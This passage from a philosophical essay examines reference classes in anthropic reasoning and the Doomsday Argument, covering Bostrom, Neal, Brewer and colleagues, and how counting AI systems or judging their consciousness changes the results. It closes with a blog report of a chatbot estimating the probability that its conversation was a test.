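| Eve conceives | one in a billion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Incubator: heads, after seeing a black beard | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blackbeards and Whitebeards: the first theory | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

### What lies between the extremes

A class only slightly wider than the minimal one is enough to deal with freak observers. In the final chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom considers a class that also includes people whose observations differ very slightly from ours. If the true temperature is 2.7, ordinary observers in this class will cluster at that value. If it is 3.1, the members will be freak observers whose readings are spread thinly over the whole range, so a much smaller fraction of them will have exactly our evidence.

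So the class must be at least that wide, and it must not separate people because of arbitrary or irrelevant differences. The requirement that it be narrower than the universal class is less firm, because it applies only to those who reject the results about Eve, UN++ and Quantum Joe.

Bostrom suspects that these limits, and any that philosophers discover later, will leave more than one permissible class. He regards a reference class as, in effect, a prior about who and when you are. Reasonable people can start with different priors about ordinary matters and never fully agree, but some priors are plainly unreasonable, such as one that would leave you thinking the moon was larger than the Earth after seeing all the evidence. He thinks we should expect the same mix of limits and freedom in choosing a class. This gives you less freedom than Leslie did, because you must accept what your class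 implies in every other case. For instance, someone who adopts the minimal class to escape the Doomsday Argument also gives up the evidence for the temperature of the microwave radiation.

A scientific result is solid when people with very different reasonable priors would all accept it. Bostrom proposes that, similarly, an argument about observers is solid when it works with almost any reasonable reference class. By this test, the conclusion that we are not freak observers is very solid, and so is his explanation that drivers so often find themselves in the slow lane because more drivers are in it. Carter's estimate of the number of improbable steps in our evolution requires slightly stronger assumptions about the class. It would fail if your class contained only people who believe that their planet is about 4.5 billion years old, because then you could learn nothing from how long our evolution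 took, but such a class would be hard to justify.

The Doomsday Argument works only if many observer-moments in the distant future belong to the same reference class as yours, although the people or machines that have them may hold different beliefs, care about different questions and have minds with a different physical structure. Bostrom considers this a very strong assumption that nobody is obliged to make.

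The reference class can also include only some posthumans. Suppose that one in a hundred of the 199.8 trillion posthumans in the earlier example resembles us enough to be in the class. The class is then about eleven times as large under the larger total as under the smaller one, and the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to 37%. It would rise to 98% if all the posthumans were included and stay at 5% if none were.

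Bostrom therefore says in a footnote that the argument counts more strongly against a future with huge numbers of people in states very like ours than against one with huge numbers of successors of any kind, since even a fairly narrow class would include the people like us. But someone who puts the moments in Incubator in separate reference classes could resist this version too. People born after the 200 billionth human would know that humanity had exceeded the smaller total, just as the white-bearded person knows that the coin landed heads.

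### Choosing a class to avoid a result

It may seem circular to reject a wide class because it gives Eve an answer we dislike, and then to reject the Doomsday Argument because it needs a wide class. Bostrom himself had objected when Leslie proposed adjusting the priors to get sensible answers. His best defence is that he needs only to resist the Doomsday Argument, not to prove its conclusion false. The argument is meant to persuade every rational person, so he can resist it by finding one reasonable class in which it fails. He says that the case of Eve is not a conclusive reason to give up the universal class.

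The limit on how narrow the class can be also rests on rejecting an unwelcome result, but rejecting this one is much easier to justify. If we accepted it, we could not learn the temperature of the cosmic microwave background from any observation. To accept the result about Eve, we only have to give up a strong intuition about a very strange situation.

Bostrom still has to explain why the class that avoids the unwelcome result is reasonable. Losing information when the lights come on justifies changing your class, but it doesn't justify leaving out the white-bearded person, since people with different beards have to share a class in Blackbeards and Whitebeards. The relevant difference seems to be that a white beard reveals how the coin landed in Incubator, but is compatible with both theories in Blackbeards and Whitebeards.

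Bostrom sketches a principle that might justify this distinction: you should follow the rule that you expect to be right for the largest share of the observer-moments that apply it. People who measure different temperatures could all be applying one rule for weighing their evidence. Eve's descendants would have nothing to apply it to, because they already know that she conceived. He sees two difficulties. It is hard to say when two people are following the same rule, and you cannot work out what share of a rule's followers will be right without probabilities that depend on which rule you adopt.

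## Avoiding the choice of class, and counting AI systems, 2006 to 2026

Bostrom compared choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, and concluded that reasonable people may choose differently. The statistician Radford Neal rejects the comparison in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He argues that a prior reflects beliefs about the world, while a choice of class is unconnected to such beliefs and reflects, if anything, an ethical judgement about who counts as one of us. Neal finds it ridiculous that this judgement should affect how likely we think our descendants are to colonise the galaxy. Suppose you expect them to do so only after they start implanting computers in their brains. Your birth rank gives you a very strong reason to doubt that they will succeed if people with implants belong to the class, but no reason if they don't.

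The choice of what to count is as open as the choice of where to draw the boundary of the reference class. Neal suggests counting intellectual communities instead of people. The past contained many separate communities, which modern communications have merged into one. If civilisation collapsed without killing everyone, there would be many again, whereas a civilisation spread across the galaxy would probably stay in contact and remain one community. We belong to one of the early communities, so by the Doomsday Argument's reasoning there will probably be few later ones, which makes colonising the galaxy more likely. Neal sees no obvious way for a supporter of the argument to rule this version out.

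Bostrom could reply that a reference class does express a belief about which observer you are likely to be. Neal's alternative does not use such beliefs.

### Using everything you remember

Neal proposes that you reason from everything you know, even the name of your kindergarten teacher, except the fact that you are the one who knows it. Your evidence is then only that someone with exactly these memories exists. He calls this full non-indexical conditioning, because philosophers use "indexical" for information that depends on words such as "I" and "now".

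In the standard example, your memories include the fact that you were about the 60 billionth human. The person with that rank has some tiny probability ε of having all your other memories too. There is a 60 billionth human whether the total is 200 billion or 200 trillion, so your evidence has probability ε on both hypotheses, and the probability of the smaller total stays at 5%. The calculation uses no facts about the people born later, so the result is the same whether or not they are posthumans.

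The method needs all your memories, including those that seem irrelevant. Neal imagines that you are one of between one and twenty subjects in an experiment, with each number equally likely. You toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If your evidence were only that some subject got this sequence, it would favour a large experiment for a bad reason, since any given sequence is more likely to occur when there are more subjects. Once you include your age, your hair colour and your opinion of rice pudding, the sequence no longer affects the result, and an experiment with twenty subjects is twenty times as likely as an experiment with one to include someone exactly like you. The same ratio follows from having been recruited from a fixed pool of candidates.

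Neal also argues that the Doomsday Argument is wrong, not merely ill-defined. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you are alone on South Georgia, on the opposite side of the Earth from the impact. The shock wave will reach you last, so you know you will be the last human to die. If you reason as a random member of the class of all humans, being the last is a thousand times as likely if 60 million people have ever lived as if 60 billion have. So you should start to wonder whether the population statistics were faked and the history books are wrong. Neal's method avoids this conclusion, because there is a last human however many came before.

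In *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, Benétreau-Dupin (2018) agrees that dependence on the reference class is the biggest problem for arguments of this kind, but doubts that Neal's method also blocks Gott's version. Neal's method does seem to block the form of Gott's version whose prior gives equal probability to every tenfold range up to some limit. It would rule out totals below your birth rank and leave the remaining ranges equally probable, so it would not favor small totals over large ones.

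### Favouring populous universes

The coin experiment also shows the method's main drawback. The more people who might have had your memories, the more likely it is that someone does. A theory that implies a trillion times as many observers is therefore favored by a factor of a trillion, as it is under SIA, so the presumptuous philosopher objection applies to Neal's method too.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show how much someone could conclude in this way from almost no evidence. Alice has spent her whole life in a cell and knows nothing about astronomy. She has no idea how likely life is to arise on a suitable planet, so she gives equal probability to every tenfold range of values, down to some very small one. Under Neal's method, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand. Our galaxy would then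 almost certainly have many planets with life.

Neal defends conclusions like this when the competing theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers fill it. He imagines that a few intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star. One theory says Earth-like planets can form anywhere in the galaxy, and another says they form only in a narrow region. The beings in our Sun's atmosphere don't know whether the Sun is in that region. When they discover us, they get ordinary evidence for the theory with more planets. We and they could tell each other everything we know, so Neal thinks we should reach the same conclusion as they do.

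He concedes that this does not refute people who accept SSA without SIA. They can also agree with the star-beings, as long as both sides use a class that includes everyone. When theories disagree about the size of the universe itself, Neal thinks we cannot draw a clear conclusion. Carlsmith's *A Stranger Priority?* (2022) goes further and argues that we should consider simply accepting the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning.

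Neal also has to assume that the universe is too small to contain duplicates of you. If each of your hundred billion neurons stores only one bit, there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories, so duplicates would require a universe vastly larger than the part we can observe. But if the universe is infinite, someone has your memories whichever theory is true, so your observations favour neither, which is the same problem Bostrom found with the minimal class.

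### A class large enough for the question

Brewer and colleagues put back the information that Neal leaves out. Their evidence is that Alice exists and that, in the same sense as under SSA, she is the one selected from the observers in the class. For the Doomsday Argument, the probability of this evidence is

ε × 1/N, provided that N is at least Alice's birth rank.

The 1/N factor returns, and so does the probability shift. But Alice in her cell now learns only that life is not so rare that we should expect no observers anywhere.

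They accept that someone who knew she was the last human would be right to lower the probability of a large past population. They add that she could hardly know this without searching the whole Earth, and that she would have far better evidence about the past than we have about the future. Ordinary statistics also misleads people with unusual data. Someone born in Monaco who knew nothing about other countries' populations would be 75% sure that Monaco had more people than the United States. Bostrom gave much the same reply about Adam, and it has the same limit here. It explains why such mistakes are rare, but Neal objected that the reasoning is unreasonable even for the person in that position.

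Brewer and colleagues think the reference class problem arises from working with population sizes and disappears if we work with proportions. For example, the Welsh share of the world's population is the British share of the world multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain. Learning that Alice is Welsh favours higher values of all three shares. A wider class adds another factor to the product but doesn't contradict the narrower one.

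They apply this to the species *Homo sapiens* and the wider genus *Homo*. Let S be the number of *Homo sapiens* who will ever live, H the number of all members of *Homo*, and f the share of *Homo* that is *Homo sapiens*, so that S = f × H. Then

- if Alice is selected from *Homo sapiens*, the probability of the evidence is proportional to 1/S, which equals 1/(f × H)
- if Alice is selected from *Homo*, it is proportional to 1/H.

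The two differ only by the factor f. If f is constant, it cancels in Bayes' theorem, so both classes favour a small H to the same degree. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the choice of class makes no difference, provided the class is at least as large as the group the question is about.

They do not test this on hypotheses that imply different values of f, but we can adapt the standard example to do so. Suppose that the smaller total consists of 200 billion *Homo sapiens*, and the larger one of the same 200 billion followed by 199.8 trillion members of later *Homo* species. Then f is 1 on the first hypothesis and 0.001 on the second, so it no longer cancels. The probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to 98% with *Homo* as the class, but stays at 5% with *Homo sapiens*. The requirement about size settles which class to use, although the two classes still give different answers.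 The question is how many members of *Homo* there will be, so *Homo sapiens* is too small a class and the answer is 98%.

Outsiders are harder to deal with. Suppose the question is how many humans there will be, and that 10^18 aliens exist whatever happens to us. The requirement sets a minimum size for the class but no maximum, so it allows both the class of all humans, which gives 98%, and the class of humans and aliens together, which gives about 5%.

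Brewer and colleagues' point about priors explains the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Under the larger total, humans would make up a thousand times as large a share of all observers, which cancels the effect of the 1/N factor. The two classes would agree if you expected the human share to be the same however many humans there were. But Brewer and colleagues write that dependence between such quantities is "the norm, not the exception". Their method gives an answer for either class, so you still have to decide whether to include the aliens.

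### Successors who count in part

Posthumans or AI systems can take the place of the later species of *Homo* in this example. Bostrom pointed out that a class that excludes them can end because its members go extinct or because they change into such successors, who might then live on in enormous numbers. Your rank is not evidence for either future over the other, because the class has 200 billion members in both. Someone could therefore accept the Doomsday Argument and still expect AI systems to fill the galaxy.

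It may also be that some successors count and others don't. Let w be the share of the 199.8 trillion successors who belong in the class. The class is then 1 + 999w times as large under the larger total as under the smaller, which gives these results for a 5% prior:

| Share of successors who count (w) | Probability of the smaller total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 10% | 84% |
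| 100% | 98% |

The probability reaches 50% when only 1.8% of the successors count. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* argues that consciousness has no sharp boundary. If so, one might instead give every successor a small weight. Giving each a weight of 1% has the same effect as fully counting one in a hundred.

You can largely ignore AI systems if you think it very unlikely that any of them count, but not if you are sure that a small fraction do. Suppose there is a 1% probability that all the successors are conscious and belong in the class, a 99% probability that none do, and that this has nothing to do with how long humanity lasts. The probability of the smaller total then rises only from 5% to 5.05%, because there is a 99% chance that the successors make no difference to the size of your class. If your doubt is about which class to use rather than about a fact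 such as consciousness, you might take a weighted average of the two answers, which gives 5.9%.

### Finding yourself human

If most observers will be digital, it may seem surprising that you are not one of them. Neal describes a similar argument about Jupiter. Suppose you think there will be at most 10^12 humans, and that if intelligent beings exist on Jupiter, there will be 10^16 of them. If the reference class is all intelligent observers, finding that you are human lowers the odds of intelligent life on Jupiter by a factor of 10,000. Neal considers this as presumptuous as anything SIA implies.

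Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, accepts this kind of reasoning and applies it to AI. The reference class is every conscious observer in all of space and time. This includes animals, which vastly outnumber us, so on this basis we should be surprised to be human. Pereira therefore weights each observer-moment by the size of the mind that has it, which makes human experience typical again. Superintelligent minds would be larger still, and once one existed there would probably be many. They would then account for most of the experience in the universe, and human minds would be very atypical. Pereira concludes that we will probably not create them.

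The weighting is open to the objection Bostrom made to Leslie's adjusted priors. Pereira has no independent measure of the size of a mind, and introduces the weights because humans would otherwise be atypical. The conclusion also depends on superintelligent AI being conscious, which Pereira thinks it probably would be. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from the fact that we find ourselves human that, if AI takes over the future, it may have no experiences.

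The standard example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose you begin with a 50% credence that the successors would all be conscious. Your birth rank raises the probability of the smaller total only to 9.5%, but given the larger total, it lowers the probability that the successors are conscious from 50% to 0.1%. If the reference class is all conscious beings, your rank is therefore mainly evidence about machine consciousness, even though you haven't examined a machine. People who reject the Doomsday Argument will find this at least as hard to believe as the argument's original conclusion.

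Brewer and colleagues are more cautious. They say that a reference class need not involve consciousness. One can use data about a rock to learn about rocks in general, and the class is then whatever set of objects the rock represents. They can therefore study life in the universe without knowing whether language models, dogs or ants are conscious. On the question of who is conscious, they say that your being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of conscious beings, and that, taken alone, it fits best with the hypothesis that you are the only conscious being.

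More direct evidence comes from examining the systems themselves. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined thirteen views about what consciousness requires, and asked experts which of 206 possible signs of consciousness various systems have. They found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and that it was much weaker than the evidence against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The evidence strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. These results bear on our credence that a certain kind of system is conscious, like the 1% above, rather than on the value of w. They also don't apply directly to the systems of the distant future, which matter most to the Doomsday Argument.

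### One model or billions of conversations

Even if we knew that AI systems were conscious, we would have to know how many observers they amount to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates in *Where is the Mind?*, which is about the identity of AI minds and not about the Doomsday Argument. One candidate is the model, meaning the program defined by its trained numerical weights, but a model behaves very differently in different conversations and doesn't change during any of them. Another is each copy running on a piece of hardware, but successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that if a computation would be conscious when run alone, it is unclear how to regard it when a computer interweaves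 it with others.

Many philosophers prefer to count conversations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin would count two minds if a company switched models halfway through a conversation. They also take seriously the view that a mind is a persona, a stable character that a model can adopt in many conversations. Jonathan Birch thinks the only plausible conscious subjects are the hardware running a model and the single forward pass, the calculation that produces one token (a fragment of text). He thinks too little connects one pass to the next for a mind to last. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries forward much more information than the text of the conversation.

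These counts differ enormously. Suppose, for illustration, that 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week with a chatbot. That makes 62 billion conversations a year, about the same as the standard human birth rank. At that rate, it would take about 3,200 years to reach the 199.8 trillion successors of the standard example. If each conversation takes a thousand forward passes and we count the passes instead, it would take a little over three years. If we count models, we would be very unlikely ever to reach that number.

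Counting observer-moments by subjective time gives yet another answer. Suppose, as a guess, that each conversation contains as much experience as ten minutes of human life. A year of conversations would then contain about 1.2 million years of experience. The eight billion people alive have nearly 7,000 times as much in the same year, so the chatbot would add almost nothing to the class, although by number of conversations it would match the whole of human history in a year. Some philosophers think the right way to count language models depends on the context. That may be acceptable when deciding whom to hold responsible for an action, but the 1/N calculation requires a single number.

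An AI system that reasons about its own situation has the same problem. In *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically* (2026), the blogger sphelps asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was that their conversation was a test. The model first took all conversations containing that question as the reference class and calculated a probability of 99.9%, using guesses about how often testers and ordinary users ask such questions. It then narrowed the class to conversations that also came with months of personal files, and settled on 45%.
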